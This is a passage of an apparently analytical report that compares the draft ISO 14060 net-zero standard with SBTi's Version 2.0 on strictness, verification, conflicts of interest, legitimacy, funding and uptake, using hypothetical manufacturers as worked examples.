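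A multinational calculates its target date by averaging the dates of the countries where it operates, weighted by its emissions in each. With 60% of its emissions in countries with a 2050 date and 40% in countries with a 2070 date, it would aim for 2058. Moving factories now would not increase its budget, because the budget depends on where it emitted in the base year.

The guidelines had addressed fairness by recommending that large organizations and those in rich countries reach net zero before 2050. The draft only encourages this in general terms. It mentions in a note that some organizations with more resources set earlier dates, and in an informative annex it recommends "higher ambition" for those with greater capacity or historical responsibility. The draft gives poorer countries more time but doesn't require richer companies to go faster to compensate.

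**Just transition** means protecting workers and communities that lose out when companies stop using fossil fuels. According to ISO, the working group dropped the separate clause on this because it could address the subject more effectively through specific requirements elsewhere. The text partly supports this. It now uses "shall" to require companies to involve affected groups in their planning, provide remedies for harm and respect Indigenous peoples' right to consent to projects on their land. But many of the requirements are vague, such as the duty to "support decent, sustainable, and inclusive work", and an auditor would find it hard to fail a company on them. A company also only has to disclose whether it took equity into account in its pathway and, if not, acknowledge this as a limitation.

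### Objections to the draft

ISO has not published the comments that national bodies submitted with their votes, so the known objections come from researchers and practitioners. NewClimate Institute published recommended changes on 20 August. According to Trellis, the institute's researchers object that the draft sets no end date for net zero, which "may create a loophole for very large companies with global value chains" to delay.

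The main text requires a company to reach net zero by the date in its pathway, but it doesn't name a latest year. The annexes give dates of 2050, 2060 and 2070, but only as recommendations (with a "should"), and only where a country has no date of its own. The requirement that pathways fit a global budget limits how late a company's date can be, but only indirectly. ISO could close the gap without changing its approach to equity by making 2070 an absolute limit and 2050 the limit for emissions in high-income countries.

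NewClimate Institute also expects that how comparable targets are will depend on the joint accounting standards that ISO and the GHG Protocol are still writing. ISO plans to take any relevant results of that work into account when it finishes drafting ISO 14060. But the joint corporate standard is not due until late 2028, so ISO 14060 will probably appear first and need an early revision.

Alexia Kelly, who directs carbon policy work at the High Tide Foundation and belongs to ISO's technical advisory group on net zero, told Trellis that most companies would not get internal approval to publish the detailed transition plan the draft requires, because it would reveal sensitive commercial and financial information. The draft does let a company withhold confidential information as long as the published plan remains credible. That should address much of her concern, although nobody yet knows how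 much a company could leave out before a validator judged the plan not credible.

Kelly also criticizes ISO for writing its own criteria for environmental certificates, such as those for low-carbon steel, when international standards already exist. The draft recommends that companies use existing frameworks to judge quality, but it introduces its own term, "environmental commodity certificates". That term excludes carbon credits, while some other schemes use a broader definition. A company that reports under several schemes would have to classify the same purchases in different ways.

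Her broadest complaint is that the standard is too complicated and expensive for smaller companies, especially in developing countries. In its current form, she wrote, it is accessible only to "the largest, richest and most well-resourced companies". Daniel Trillos, ICONTEC's director of standardization, had argued the opposite in ISO's launch statement, saying that the process reflected the perspectives of developed and developing economies and would leave no one behind.

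Kelly has the better argument on cost. The draft lets start-ups outside high-income countries set their first interim target per unit of output, and an annex suggests simpler methods for small companies, such as setting Scope 3 targets for only their largest categories. But a company that follows the annex instead of the full requirements cannot claim conformity. Even to make a transition plan claim, the 120-employee furniture maker would have to calculate a Scope 1 budget, test its Scope 3 categories for significance, plan for removals and report every year. ISO could give small companies simpler requirements and a separate claim, provided that the wording made the difference clear to customers. Trellis reported no reply from ISO to either critic.

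## Strictness: the ISO draft and the SBTi standard compared

The draft of ISO 14060 asks for more than SBTi's standard in some clauses and less in others, and ISO may still change any of them before publication. SBTi's chair, Francesco Starace, makes the ISO standard sound more entry-level than the draft is. In the foreword to SBTi's Version 2.0, he calls it complementary and says it may attract companies "as they first engage with the net-zero transition".

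### One manufacturer under both texts

The furniture maker is too small for a full comparison because SBTi exempts it from Scope 3 targets. A hypothetical washing machine maker with 1,500 employees falls in SBTi's Category A, so the stricter rules apply to it. All its factories are in a country with a 2050 net-zero date.

| Scope | Source | 2025 (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gas furnaces and paint ovens | 20,000 |
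| 2 | Electricity from the grid | 10,000 |
| 3 | Steel, plastic and electronics from suppliers | 100,000 |
| 3 | Electricity that customers use to run the machines | 150,000 |
| 3 | Hauliers under contract | 10,000 |
| 3 | Scrapping of old machines | 6,000 |
| 3 | Employees' commuting | 4,000 |
| Total | | 300,000 |

The company's Scope 1 emissions have been 20,000 tonnes every year since 2020, and it plans to cut them to 2,000 by 2050. It calculates two sets of targets, one with SBTi's straight-line method and the other with the IEA scenario in the ISO draft.

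| | ISO draft | SBTi Version 2.0 | Stricter for this company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term target | Required, for all 300,000 tonnes | Optional | ISO |
| Latest net-zero date | 2050 here, up to 2070 in some countries | 2050 everywhere | Neither |
| Interim targets | After five years, then up to ten years apart | Every five years | SBTi |
| Scope 1 | At most 262,000 tonnes in total, 2025–2050 | 16,400 tonnes in 2030 | ISO on the total, SBTi on 2030 |
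| Scope 2 | Low-carbon share first, then the grid's actual emissions | Emissions cut or low-carbon share, with limits on contracts | ISO in the long term, SBTi on contracts |
| Scope 3 emissions under interim targets | At least 260,000 tonnes | 250,000 tonnes | ISO, slightly |
| Type of Scope 3 target | Emissions cut | Emissions cut, or a share of suppliers with targets, among others | ISO |
| Carbon credits | Don't count; some climate finance is compulsory | Don't count; contributions are voluntary | ISO, slightly |
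| Certificates for low-carbon steel | Cannot replace cuts | Can support a target if direct cuts are not possible | ISO |
| Removals before net zero | Milestones within five years, of any size | 1% of emissions from 2035, rising to 100% | ISO until 2035, then SBTi |
| Removals at net zero | Storage for 100 years, or a mechanism that covers the risk | Durability rules, for companies with a net-zero target | ISO, if the company sets no net-zero target with SBTi |
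| Missed Scope 3 target | Payment for the excess; the claim is at risk | New targets; removals recommended | ISO, for now |

SBTi calculates the manufacturer's 2030 targets along a line that ends in 2050, but it doesn't require the company to commit to a long-term target. The ISO draft requires that commitment from the start, for every scope.

If the same factories were in a country with a 2070 net-zero date, SBTi would be much stricter than the ISO draft. The ISO budget factor for industry would rise from 18.1 to 29.5, so the company's Scope 1 emissions could total 490,000 tonnes from 2025 to 2070. On SBTi's straight line, the company would emit 286,000 tonnes by 2050. If it then continued at its residual 2,000 tonnes a year, it would reach 326,000 tonnes by 2070, so the ISO draft would allow it 50% more.

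**Scope 1.** SBTi's straight line to 2050 allows 24,000 tonnes more in total than the ISO budget, so ISO is stricter on total emissions. But if the company skips the recommended deduction for its emissions since 2020, the ISO budget rises to 362,000 tonnes, and SBTi's line is much stricter.

The ISO draft also lets the company spread the budget over the years as it likes. It could choose 18,000 tonnes for 2030 instead of SBTi's 16,400, if its emissions then averaged no more than about 7,400 tonnes a year until 2050. That plan is risky because it leaves the hard cuts to future managers, who would be constrained by what remained of the budget. SBTi's five-year targets constrain today's managers more.

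**Scope 2.** Under the ISO draft, the manufacturer could count electricity certificates from a 40-year-old hydroelectric dam towards its interim targets, because the accounting standards the draft relies on set no age limit for power plants. SBTi generally accepts only plants up to 15 years old, since paying an old dam builds no new capacity. In the long term, the ISO draft requires the manufacturer to use its local grid's average emissions. SBTi now does the same for emissions targets, according to the *Main Changes Document*, but the manufacturer can avoid this by setting a target for its share of low-carbon electricity instead.

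SBTi may tighten its standard further. Hans and Mooldijk report that it announced a call for evidence on hourly matching in June 2026, which might lead to a more mandatory role for hourly matching in a later version.

**Scope 3.** SBTi's 5% threshold is 13,500 tonnes for this company. Only the emissions from its suppliers and from its customers' electricity use each exceed that, so the company can leave out the other 20,000 tonnes. Under the ISO test, the hauliers count too, as they did for the furniture maker. Employees' commuting might also count, if the company considers 4,000 tonnes substantial. The company can leave out the scrapping of old machines, because those emissions are small and hard to influence.

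The two texts cover almost the same emissions, but SBTi's test is easier for outsiders to check because the ISO draft lets each company set its own threshold for "large". The draft does make exclusions less attractive, because a company that leaves out a source that is large or that it can influence must still set an activity target for it, such as a number of deliveries by electric van.

The type of target matters more than the difference of a few thousand tonnes. With SBTi's supplier option, the company could at first be on track to meet its target while its suppliers' emissions stayed at 100,000 tonnes. Under the ISO draft, it can set a supplier target only if it also sets one for actual emissions.

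Under both texts, carbon credits can't meet a target, but the rules differ on certificates for low-carbon materials. Suppose the company can't obtain low-carbon steel and instead buys certificates representing an emissions saving of 10,000 tonnes at a steelworks that supplies somebody else. SBTi would let the certificates support the company's target, with separate reporting. ISO would also let the company buy them, but not as a substitute for cutting emissions in its own inventory. ISO's approach keeps the target tied to that inventory, but it gives the company less reason to pay a premium that the first clean steelworks may need.

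**Removals.** The company's first removal milestone under the ISO draft would come around 2030, but that milestone might not involve removing any CO2. SBTi's requirement starts later and is more definite. If SBTi keeps the 1% figure and the company emits 200,000 tonnes in 2035, it must support 2,000 tonnes of removals that year.

The ISO draft's 100-year rule applies to every company that claims to have reached net zero. SBTi has added its own requirements on the expected durability of removals at net zero, but only companies that choose a net-zero target have to meet them. Before a company reaches net zero, SBTi's voluntary programme accepts both long-lived and short-lived removals.

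Suppose the manufacturer promises to cut the Scope 3 emissions covered by its targets by 18% by 2030 but manages only 5%. Its emissions would be 247,000 tonnes instead of 213,200, an overshoot of 16%. Under the ISO draft, it could keep its claim for up to three years with a public disclaimer, but it would have to pay for climate action to address the excess 33,800 tonnes. If it also missed the next target, it would lose the claim without a second grace period. SBTi would ask it to explain the obstacles and set new targets from its current emissions. Until SBTi publishes its minimum progress criteria, its treatment is clearly milder.

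The ISO rule can also deny the grace period to a company that has cut its combined Scope 1 and 2 emissions, because it requires reductions in *each* scope. If the manufacturer replaces half its gas furnaces with electric ones, its Scope 1 emissions might fall by 10,000 tonnes while its Scope 2 emissions rise by 4,000. That is a net reduction of 6,000 tonnes, but the company would no longer qualify for the grace period if it missed its Scope 3 target. ISO could fix this by applying the condition to Scopes 1 and 2 combined.

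Which text is harder to satisfy therefore depends on the company. A rich-country manufacturer with a large supply chain would probably find the ISO draft more demanding, while one with factories in a country with a 2070 net-zero date would find SBTi harder. The ISO draft is much harder for the 120-employee furniture maker, because it gives small companies no easier route to a net-zero claim.

### Who has to check

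The ISO draft does not require independent verification. Clause 15 lets a company choose who validates or verifies its claims, so the washing machine maker could use its own finance department. Press reports that say otherwise are wrong, but the mistake is understandable because ISO promises "validated and verified claims" in its guide, which most readers would take to mean an outside audit.

ISO made this choice because of its neutrality principle, which is part of the ISO/IEC Directives. The principle works well for most of ISO's subjects. A government can cite ISO standards for both lifts and door handles, but demand independent tests for lifts and accept the manufacturer's word for door handles. ISO 9001, the quality management standard, doesn't require certification either, but many customers insist on it.

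The ISO draft encourages third-party checking about as far as the principle allows. A note describes it as best practice, and an annex lists it among the ways a company can show "higher ambition". SBTi requires much of this checking from every large company.

The draft is stricter about other people's claims, and requires an accredited body to verify a removal before a programme issues a credit for it. If the manufacturer buys 1,000 credits from a forest project, an outsider has checked those 1,000 tonnes, but nobody outside the company needs to check its own 300,000 tonnes.

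### How accredited checking works

If the manufacturer does hire a third party, the draft refers to three standards, though it also accepts other recognized ones.

- **ISO/IEC 17029** contains general rules for organizations that validate or verify claims of any kind. They must identify and manage threats to their impartiality, and they can't both advise a client on a claim and check that same claim.
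- **ISO 14065** adds requirements for those that check environmental information, including the expertise that their teams need.
- **ISO 14064-3** sets out how to check a greenhouse gas statement.

A national accreditation body, such as UKAS, assesses whether the checking firm meets the requirements for such firms. It reviews the firm's procedures and files, watches its staff at work, and can suspend or withdraw accreditation. It does not repeat the firm's checks on each client.

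A verification of the manufacturer's 2025 emissions would go roughly like this:

1. The company and the verifier agree on what to check, against which criteria and how thoroughly. They also need a threshold for errors that matter. At 5%, it would be 15,000 tonnes.
2. The verifier looks for the places where errors are most likely. Gas bills are usually reliable, so it plans to spend more time on the steel suppliers' data and on how often customers run their machines.
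3. It collects evidence by visiting factories, comparing invoices with meter readings and recalculating samples.
4. It adds up the errors. Suppose the company used an outdated figure for steel, which hid 9,000 tonnes, and forgot a supplier of motors, which hid another 8,000. Each error is below the threshold, but together they exceed it. The company must correct its figures to get a clean opinion.
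5. Somebody who took no part in the work reviews it, and the firm issues its opinion.

How much a reader can rely on the verifier's opinion depends on the level of assurance. With reasonable assurance, the verifier concludes that the figures are correct in all material respects. With limited assurance, it does fewer tests and reports only that it found no sign of a material error. A reader can't tell from the word "verified" which level the company chose.

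For the 2050 target, the firm would test assumptions instead, such as whether the grid operator plans to connect the electric furnaces.

Companies that check themselves must also follow ISO 14064-3 or another recognized standard, so clause 15 doesn't exempt them from proper checks. A good internal audit team could find both errors in the example, but no accreditation body would notice if the team didn't look for them.

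### How SBTi divides the work

Under SBTi's *Standard & system overview* (2026), the company and its own auditor check the data, while a validation body such as SBTi's subsidiary checks the target.

| | ISO draft, any company | SBTi, larger companies | SBTi, smaller companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base-year emissions | Checker of the company's choice | Outside auditor, limited assurance | No outside audit required |
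| Targets | Checker of the company's choice | Validation body | Validation body |
| Transition plan | Checker tests whether the assumptions are reasonable | Validation body confirms that the required elements are there | As for larger companies |
| Progress | Checker of the company's choice | Outside auditor, then validation body | Validation body, using the company's own figures |

Under SBTi, the washing machine maker must therefore have outsiders examine its emissions at the start of a five-year cycle and its progress at the end. It must also resolve any serious problems from earlier assessments before SBTi approves its next targets. The furniture maker gets an outside check of its targets, but SBTi would accept the company's own figures for the boiler and vans.

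The SBTi standard is less strict than the ISO draft about the plan, because SBTi's validators don't judge whether it is feasible. If the manufacturer's plan relied on a furnace that nobody makes, an accredited ISO validator should object, but SBTi's validators would only confirm that the plan listed its assumptions. An ISO claim checked by an accredited validator could therefore be better tested than an SBTi target, but an ISO claim that the company checked itself would be much less reliable than either.

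### Conflicts of interest

A company that checks itself has a conflict of interest, because it wants the claim and also decides whether it deserves it. The conflict matters most where the draft calls for judgement. The finance department would decide whether its employer's threshold for "large" emissions is sensible, or whether a remaining furnace is too expensive to replace. If an employee says no, the company may have to withdraw a claim that the board has already announced.

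Internal checks have some merit. They are cheap, which matters for small companies, and insiders know where the data are weak. Misleading claims can also bring legal trouble, but a court usually acts only after somebody outside the company has found the problem, and outsiders are less likely to find it when the company checks itself.

A customer that checks a manufacturer's figures is not fully independent. If the customer is a retailer, for example, the emissions from making and using the machines also count toward its own Scope 3, so its emissions look lower too if the manufacturer underreports. The retailer therefore has a reason not to check carefully when its own target is due, although fear of a scandal would push it the other way.

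**A verifier whom the client chooses and pays** has a reason to be lenient, because a strict one may lose the contract. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2013) shows experimentally that this can ruin an audit system. Industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat had to hire outside auditors to measure their pollution, and the auditors systematically reported levels just below the legal limit when the true levels were typically higher. For a random group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had some of their readings rechecked. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the plants then reduced their pollution.

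Accreditation deals with part of this problem by keeping out incompetent firms, separating advice from checking and giving verifiers a licence they can lose. But the client still chooses and pays the verifier, and those were two of the things the experiment changed. Carbon verifiers in other countries may well be more honest than the auditors in Gujarat were, but they have the same incentive. So do the auditors SBTi relies on, whom larger companies hire to check their emissions data.

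SBTi earns fees from approvals, but it has little reason to approve a target that fails its criteria, because one applicant's fee is worth little compared with the damage from a scandal. The greater risk is that SBTi writes the criteria to suit applicants. Its 2023 reorganization reduced that risk but did not remove it.

SBTi could open validation to independent accredited firms. This would weaken the link between its criteria and its income, but companies could then look for the most lenient validator, which they can't do when there is only one. SBTi could get most of the benefits of both arrangements by assigning validators to applicants and collecting the fees itself, as in the Gujarat experiment.

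ISO doesn't approve anyone's claims, so it earns no income from approvals, but some of its members have a commercial interest in the standard. BSI, for example, co-leads the drafting and sells the Net Zero Pathway, so it would benefit from a standard that companies will pay to be checked against, although the other national bodies limit its influence.

Self-checking is the most serious of these conflicts, because it can mean that no outsider reviews a company's claim. ISO can't ban it without abandoning the neutrality principle, but it could make self-checking visible to customers. The draft already requires a claim to include information on how it was checked, but the shortest wording it permits is a phrase such as "on a net zero aligned pathway" with a link to a report, and customers rarely follow such links. ISO could require self-checked claims to include the words "checked by the company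 itself" even in the short form. Companies could still choose their checker, but many would probably hire an outside one to avoid printing those words.

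## Legitimacy: who writes the criteria and who pays

Companies and governments may ignore even strict criteria if they don't accept the body that wrote them. Political scientists divide a rule-maker's legitimacy into input legitimacy, which means the people affected by the rules have a fair say in making them, and output legitimacy, which means the rules achieve their purpose. The two can conflict. If the furniture maker's foreign steel supplier gets a say, it may ask for a later net-zero date, which would be fairer to the supplier but worse for the climate.

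### The case for ISO

ISO's supporters point to its open comment periods, its search for consensus and its equal voting, in which Kenya's vote counts as much as Germany's. In Trellis' *An inside look at how corporate net-zero standards are made* (2025), an expert who sat in the working groups of both ISO and SBTi describes SBTi as advancing the "frontier of good practice" and ISO as developing frameworks that governments can accept as "common international good practice".

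Even critics of ISO's process accept that its texts carry legal weight. Faecks and Lyngseth (2025), writing for two environmental groups in *Harmonisation of ISO and GHG-P standards must raise the quality bar*, want more openness from ISO but note that emissions trading schemes already rely on its greenhouse gas standards. ISO reminds reviewers on the cover of the ISO 14060 draft that national regulations may one day refer to such texts.

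Trade law gives governments a further reason to use international standards. Article 2.4 of the Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, part of the *Agreement Establishing the World Trade Organization*, requires a government that needs a technical regulation for a product to use the relevant international standard as a basis, if one exists or is about to be completed. The government may depart from the standard if it would be "an ineffective or inappropriate means" of reaching a legitimate objective, for instance because of climate, geography or technology.

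Governments have lost cases over this article. In 2002 the WTO's Appellate Body ruled for Peru against an EU regulation that reserved the name "sardines" for a single species. An international food standard allowed the name for other species with a qualifier, such as the country of origin. But Peru had to prove that the standard would have served the EU's aims.

Article 2.4 has limited relevance to net zero because it covers rules about products, including their labels. The draft of ISO 14060 excludes products, services and any claims about them, according to ISO's guide, so a government that required the furniture maker to adopt a net-zero plan could probably disregard the standard without breaking the article. ISO 14068 does cover products, so a country whose exporters use it could challenge the EU's ban on offset-based claims. The EU would have a good defence, because a standard that permits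 such claims is a poor way to stop them from misleading consumers.

The article does favour ISO over private rivals. The treaty doesn't list the bodies whose standards count, but in a 2012 dispute over "dolphin-safe" tuna labels, the Appellate Body held that a standards body must be open to all WTO members to qualify. SBTi has no national members, so its criteria would probably not count.

### The case for SBTi

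Thomas Hale, a professor of public policy at Oxford, argues in the Kleinman Center for Energy Policy's *The Net-Zero Governance Conveyor Belt* that private standards can be ambitious partly because they limit who helps write them. The participants are mostly leaders who already accept the goal, and they can focus on decarbonization alone. At ISO, incumbent industries take part through their national bodies, and just over a quarter of the votes can block a draft. SBTi also has full-time staff to review research and test new methods, offers its standards for free, and can revise them without an international ballot.

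Outsiders can see how SBTi chooses its experts. According to Net Zero Climate, SBTi publishes the terms of reference, member names and minutes of its expert working groups and its Technical Council. It also has rules for balancing interests among the members. The working groups only give advice.

SBTi's board is harder to defend. No written rule requires a balance of interests among its nine trustees, and the founding organizations have permanent seats, although the UN Global Compact's seat has no vote. SBTi also has no separate body to check that it follows its own procedures, so the trustees do this themselves. In 2024, the trustees announced a decision on carbon credits before the procedure was complete. At ISO, a Technical Management Board checks procedure, and none of its members sit on the governing council.

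SBTi only partly deserves its reputation for speed. It published its first net-zero standard in 2021 and its second in 2026, with smaller updates in between. If ISO publishes ISO 14060 in 2027, it will also have taken about five years to replace its 2022 guidelines.

### Who sits on ISO's committees

Countries with equal votes can have very unequal influence. ISO and similar bodies need to keep only minimal records, so the political scientists Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli surveyed more than 2,000 firms and conducted over 200 interviews for their book *The New Global Rulers*. They summarize the results in *The Privatization of Regulation in the World Economy* (The Regulatory Review, 2011).

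Büthe and Mattli argue that a country's influence in these bodies depends on whether its companies and other interested groups hear about a project early and then present a unified position, not on its economic power. European standards bodies help European groups do both for product standards, so European interests tend to prevail at ISO. In financial accounting, American institutions are better organized and American interests tend to prevail. *The Politics of Nuts and Bolts—and Nanotechnology*, the chapter on ISO and the IEC in *The New Global Rulers*, adds that the procedures reward early involvement that nobody contests, since whoever writes the first draft sets the terms and everyone else has to organize objections.

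The net-zero work fits this pattern. BSI describes itself as the originator of the 2021 declaration in which ISO's members committed to climate action. Kaya Axelsson of Oxford Net Zero then wrote the seed document for the guidelines, and BSI hosted the workshops. BSI now co-leads the group drafting ISO 14060, and Canada's national body runs the secretariat of the responsible subcommittee. The other co-leader, Colombia's ICONTEC, is the exception. British influence may well have made the guidelines stricter, since the seed document built on Axelsson's survey of existing voluntary schemes. But although each country has one vote in the ballot, influence over the drafting is much less equal.

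Money also limits who can take part. ISO leaves national bodies and employers to pay for experts' time. The net-zero group has met for 41 days. If a company values an expert's time at $800 a day, attending all of them would cost $32,800, before preparation and travel. A multinational or a large consultancy can easily justify this, but the furniture maker and most campaign groups can't. Faecks and Lyngseth write that ISO's working groups often overrepresent larger companies for this reason, and that outside organizations with liaison status have limited rights. ISO uses donations to help developing countries participate, which reduces the problem but is unlikely to remove it.

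Outsiders can't tell how unbalanced the net-zero group is, because ISO doesn't publish the names or employers of its experts. ISO explained to Net Zero Climate that its standards are meant to represent national positions, so a list of names could exaggerate the weight of individuals. It also said that listing 60,000 experts working on more than 4,500 standards would be a burden.

The reviewers rejected the first reason, because who framed the text still matters even if there is a consultation later. The second reason is no stronger, because ISO could publish a member list for one contested working group without doing so for every committee on an uncontroversial subject such as pipe fittings. It could at least say how many members come from industry, consultancies, governments and NGOs.

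This secrecy now affects the GHG Protocol too, which had been more open. It names the members of its own working groups, but nobody publishes the membership of its joint groups with ISO. Danny Cullenward resigned from the GHG Protocol's Independent Standards Board in June 2026, partly because he considered these joint groups "heavily tilted in favor of industry interests". Without the membership lists, readers cannot check whether he is right.

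SBTi also hears mostly from industry, but it published a breakdown of its survey responses, so outsiders can see this. ISO has given only the total number of comments on the earlier drafts of ISO 14060.

On fair participation, ISO gives a vote to countries that have no say at SBTi, but unlike SBTi, it does not let the public see who advised it.

### Who pays

SBTi used to rely mainly on donations, which still supplied 72.8% of its funding in 2024. Its main donors have included the Bezos Earth Fund and the IKEA Foundation. Net Zero Climate reports that most of the charity's money has come from its validation subsidiary since 2025, because many more companies are having their targets validated. SBTi names its donors but not the amount each one gives. Net Zero Climate discloses that the IKEA Foundation also funded the review.

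In the early 2020s, SBTi charged a large company $9,500 to validate its near-term targets and a small one $1,000. These fees are too small to give any single applicant much power over SBTi, which makes them safer in one respect than dependence on a few foundations. But almost all applicants would like easier criteria, whereas donors' aims vary. Fees are now SBTi's main source of income, and it loses that source if the criteria become so demanding that many companies stay away.

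Donations can cause problems even when a body tries to keep donors away from technical work. In 2025 the GHG Protocol set up a Donor Council and barred it from engaging directly with the technical working groups. Net Zero Climate found that EY, an accounting firm on the council, also facilitated the group on forest carbon accounting. EY appears to have written the memo summarizing the group's deliberations for the Independent Standards Board.

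ISO funds its standards work through membership fees, which depend on each country's national income and trade, and through sales of standards. It therefore has less reason than SBTi to please applicants, but it needs readers to pay. ISO priced the 2023 edition of its carbon neutrality standard at 196 Swiss francs for 44 pages. It also charges for the draft of ISO 14060, although Kenya's standards body has posted that draft online for free. The SBTi and GHG Protocol standards are free to download.

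These prices are trivial for a company. The furniture maker might even find ISO cheaper, because it could buy the standard and check its own compliance, whereas SBTi's standard is free to read but validation costs money. The price matters more to outsiders. A customer or journalist would have to buy the standard, and possibly ISO's accounting standard as well, to learn what "on a net zero aligned pathway" requires.

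Charging for a standard becomes hard to justify once a law relies on it. In 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the public was entitled to see several European standards on toy safety, because they formed part of EU law. ISO could avoid such disputes by releasing ISO 14060 for free, as it did with the 2022 guidelines.

### From voluntary scheme to law

Hale proposes using private and formal bodies in sequence, dividing the work between them much as the UN expert group recommended in 2022. He calls this a conveyor belt from voluntary schemes to law.

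In this argument, each stage helps the next. SBTi can't compel companies that never apply, but the first companies to follow a private scheme show what is feasible. That makes regulation easier, because governments struggle to regulate something no company has tried. ISO then turns the early adopters' practice into a text that auditors everywhere can use. Campaigners can cite that text to legislators as a benchmark, and businesses that already follow it will ask for national rules to match. Hale's precedent is climate risk disclosure, which began as voluntary reporting through CDP. A G20-backed task force then refined it, and governments are increasingly making it mandatory.

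Several Oxford researchers want to speed up the process. In the Blavatnik School of Government's *Enforce net zero global ground rules say Oxford academics*, Hale and his colleagues call for enforceable rules because voluntary pledges have not led to enough action. *A systematic review of the voluntary governance landscape* (2026) identifies points, such as interim targets, on which existing guidance agrees enough for them to go into formal standards and regulation now. Some of these researchers helped build the process they recommend. Hale co-chaired the group that reviewed Race to Zero's partners, and Axelsson helped write the ISO guidelines.

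Sceptics expect criteria to weaken as they move into ISO standards, because a body that needs consensus has to satisfy its most reluctant members. Hale takes this risk seriously, and he and the political scientist Jessica Green warned in Good Authority's *New net zero standards could transform the climate unless they’re derailed* that well-organized industries can capture a standard.

Green and Hale's forestry example shows that private bodies face a version of the same problem. The Forest Stewardship Council gave NGOs and industry equal weight, so industry groups founded a rival label with less strict rules. Companies that found the Council's label too demanding could switch, and it struggled to win market share. Later, an EU programme against illegal logging prompted both labels to tighten their rules, which shows that governments can also make criteria stricter.

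Hale thought the 2022 ISO guidelines had defied the sceptics, because they closely matched the leading voluntary criteria. *A systematic review of the voluntary governance landscape* likewise treats wide participation in the guidelines as a protection against competing interests. But the guidelines are a weak test, because national bodies never voted on them and a company that disliked a clause could ignore it. Hale himself expected more specific standards to be the harder test, and three later revisions provide better evidence.

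| Revision | What became stricter | What became weaker | Did national bodies vote? |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAS 2060 to ISO 14068-1 (2023) | A first claim needs an actual cut in emissions | Nothing major | Yes |
| ISO guidelines to the draft of ISO 14060 (2026) | Recommendations became requirements; Scope 1 has a budget | Net-zero dates as late as 2070; cost can justify residual emissions | Yes, but ISO has not published the result |
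| SBTi Version 1 to Version 2.0 (2026) | Transition plans; a check at the end of each cycle | A net-zero target is optional | No |

ISO's process tightened the lax carbon neutrality criteria and loosened parts of the strict net-zero ones, as one would expect from a search for the middle ground. However, SBTi was worried about losing companies and also loosened some of its criteria, even though no country had a vote there.

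There is also a simpler explanation for what happened to the ISO guidelines. People have little reason to oppose strict wording in a text that binds nobody. When the working group replaced "should" with "shall", everyone who might have to comply gained a reason to argue about dates and costs. Three revisions are too few to tell these explanations apart, but they count against the idea that national voting is the only thing that weakens criteria.

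People can also disagree about whether a later date is a weakness. Later dates allow more emissions, but it would be strange to give poorer countries a vote and then object when the result takes account of their circumstances. The process worked as designed if those countries' national bodies asked for the later dates, but it looks more like capture if the request came from multinationals with factories there. ISO could settle the question by publishing the comments on each draft and who made them.

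Governments have put private standards into law without waiting for ISO. Hansen (2026), in *The conveyor belt of progress*, suggests replacing the conveyor belt metaphor with an elevator, which can skip floors or go back down. A Californian law, for example, requires companies with revenue above $1 billion to report their emissions under the GHG Protocol from August 2026, with no ISO standard in between. Climate Group observes that legislators are adopting the standards of small private non-profits, which brings those groups more scrutiny.

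The US government tried to do the same with SBTi. In 2022 it proposed requiring companies with more than $50 million a year in federal contracts to set targets through SBTi, but it withdrew the proposal in January 2025. Under that rule, contractors would have needed the approval of a private body in which the US government had no vote. ISO 14060 could help in this situation, because a government can cite it without handing decisions to SBTi.

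But a formal standard doesn't determine what governments do. France requires companies that call a product carbon neutral to publish an emissions report based on ISO 14067, ISO's product footprint standard. The EU went further than ISO and banned offset-based product claims.

Such strict laws are still unusual. Trellis' *Voluntary climate action isn’t so voluntary anymore* cites an Oxford database of climate rules in 37 jurisdictions. In the latest policy cycle, governments strengthened rules 82 times and weakened them 42 times, but only a minority of the regulations require what the best voluntary criteria do. Criteria may therefore become less strict when governments turn standards into law, and by more than when ISO turns private criteria into standards.

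## Uptake and effect on emissions

Net-zero criteria lower emissions only if companies adopt them and then cut more than they otherwise would have. Adoption of SBTi's standard is easy to measure because SBTi lists the companies it has validated. Jendrischik (2026), in *Science Based Targets*, counted 12,162 of them in mid-October 2026, more than half of them small or medium-sized. SBTi's *Target dashboard* shows that only 2,846 of them, or 23%, have a validated net-zero target. Another 2,163 companies have promised to set targets but haven't yet.

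SBTi validated its first company in 2015, its 1,000th in 2021 and its 10,000th in January 2026, according to SBTi (2026).

### Who has joined

At the end of 2025, 49% of the validated companies had their headquarters in Europe, 36% in Asia and 11% in North America, which left 4% for the rest of the world. Japan had 2,091, more than twice as many as the United States. SBTi (2026) also compared its list with the main stock indices:

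| Index or list | Share of companies with validated targets, end of 2025 |
|---|---|
| CAC 40 (France) | 70% |
| DAX 40 (Germany) | 68% |
| FTSE 100 (United Kingdom) | 53% |
| Nikkei 225 (Japan) | 49% |
| S&P 500 (United States) | 39% |
| Forbes Global 2000 (worldwide) | 33% |
| BSE 200 (India) | 14% |
| CSI 300 (China) | 4% |

The number of Chinese companies with targets almost doubled in 2025, to 598, but only about a dozen are in the CSI 300. Many of the others are probably suppliers whose foreign customers want them to have a target.

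Companies with validated targets make up more than 40% of the world's stock market value and, according to SBTi, a quarter of global revenue as of mid-2025. Their share of emissions is probably lower than their share of market value. A software company can have a high market value and very low emissions, and energy companies and utilities make up only 3% of SBTi's list, partly because SBTi turns away most fossil fuel producers.

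SBTi's growth also overstates how quickly new commitments are appearing. Its list grew by 25% between the end of 2025 and mid-October 2026. Over roughly the same period, Net Zero Tracker's *Net Zero Stocktake 2026* found no increase in commitments among the 4,062 governments and large companies it follows, 47% of which have a net-zero or similar target. SBTi can still grow by signing up smaller companies and by validating targets that large companies already had. *Corporate net zero targets* (Dietz and Hastreiter, 2026) found that among 1,972 large companies, mostly in high-emitting sectors, the number with a long-term net-zero target had already risen from 70 in 2019 to 1,236 in 2024.

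### How far an ISO standard can spread

The use of ISO's own climate documents is much harder to count. Anyone can follow IWA 42 without telling ISO. Companies that use the carbon neutrality standard can hire BSI, NQA or another verifier, but each deals only with its own clients. ISO 14060 can't have users until ISO publishes it.

The uptake of ISO 14001, ISO's environmental management standard, gives a better idea of ISO's potential reach. More than 670,000 organizations use the standard, according to BriefGlance's *New ISO 14001 Standard Launches with Proof of Climate Impact* (2026). That is about 55 times the number of companies with SBTi targets, although ISO 14001 has been available for thirty years and SBTi's targets for only eleven.

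Several features help a standard like this to spread:

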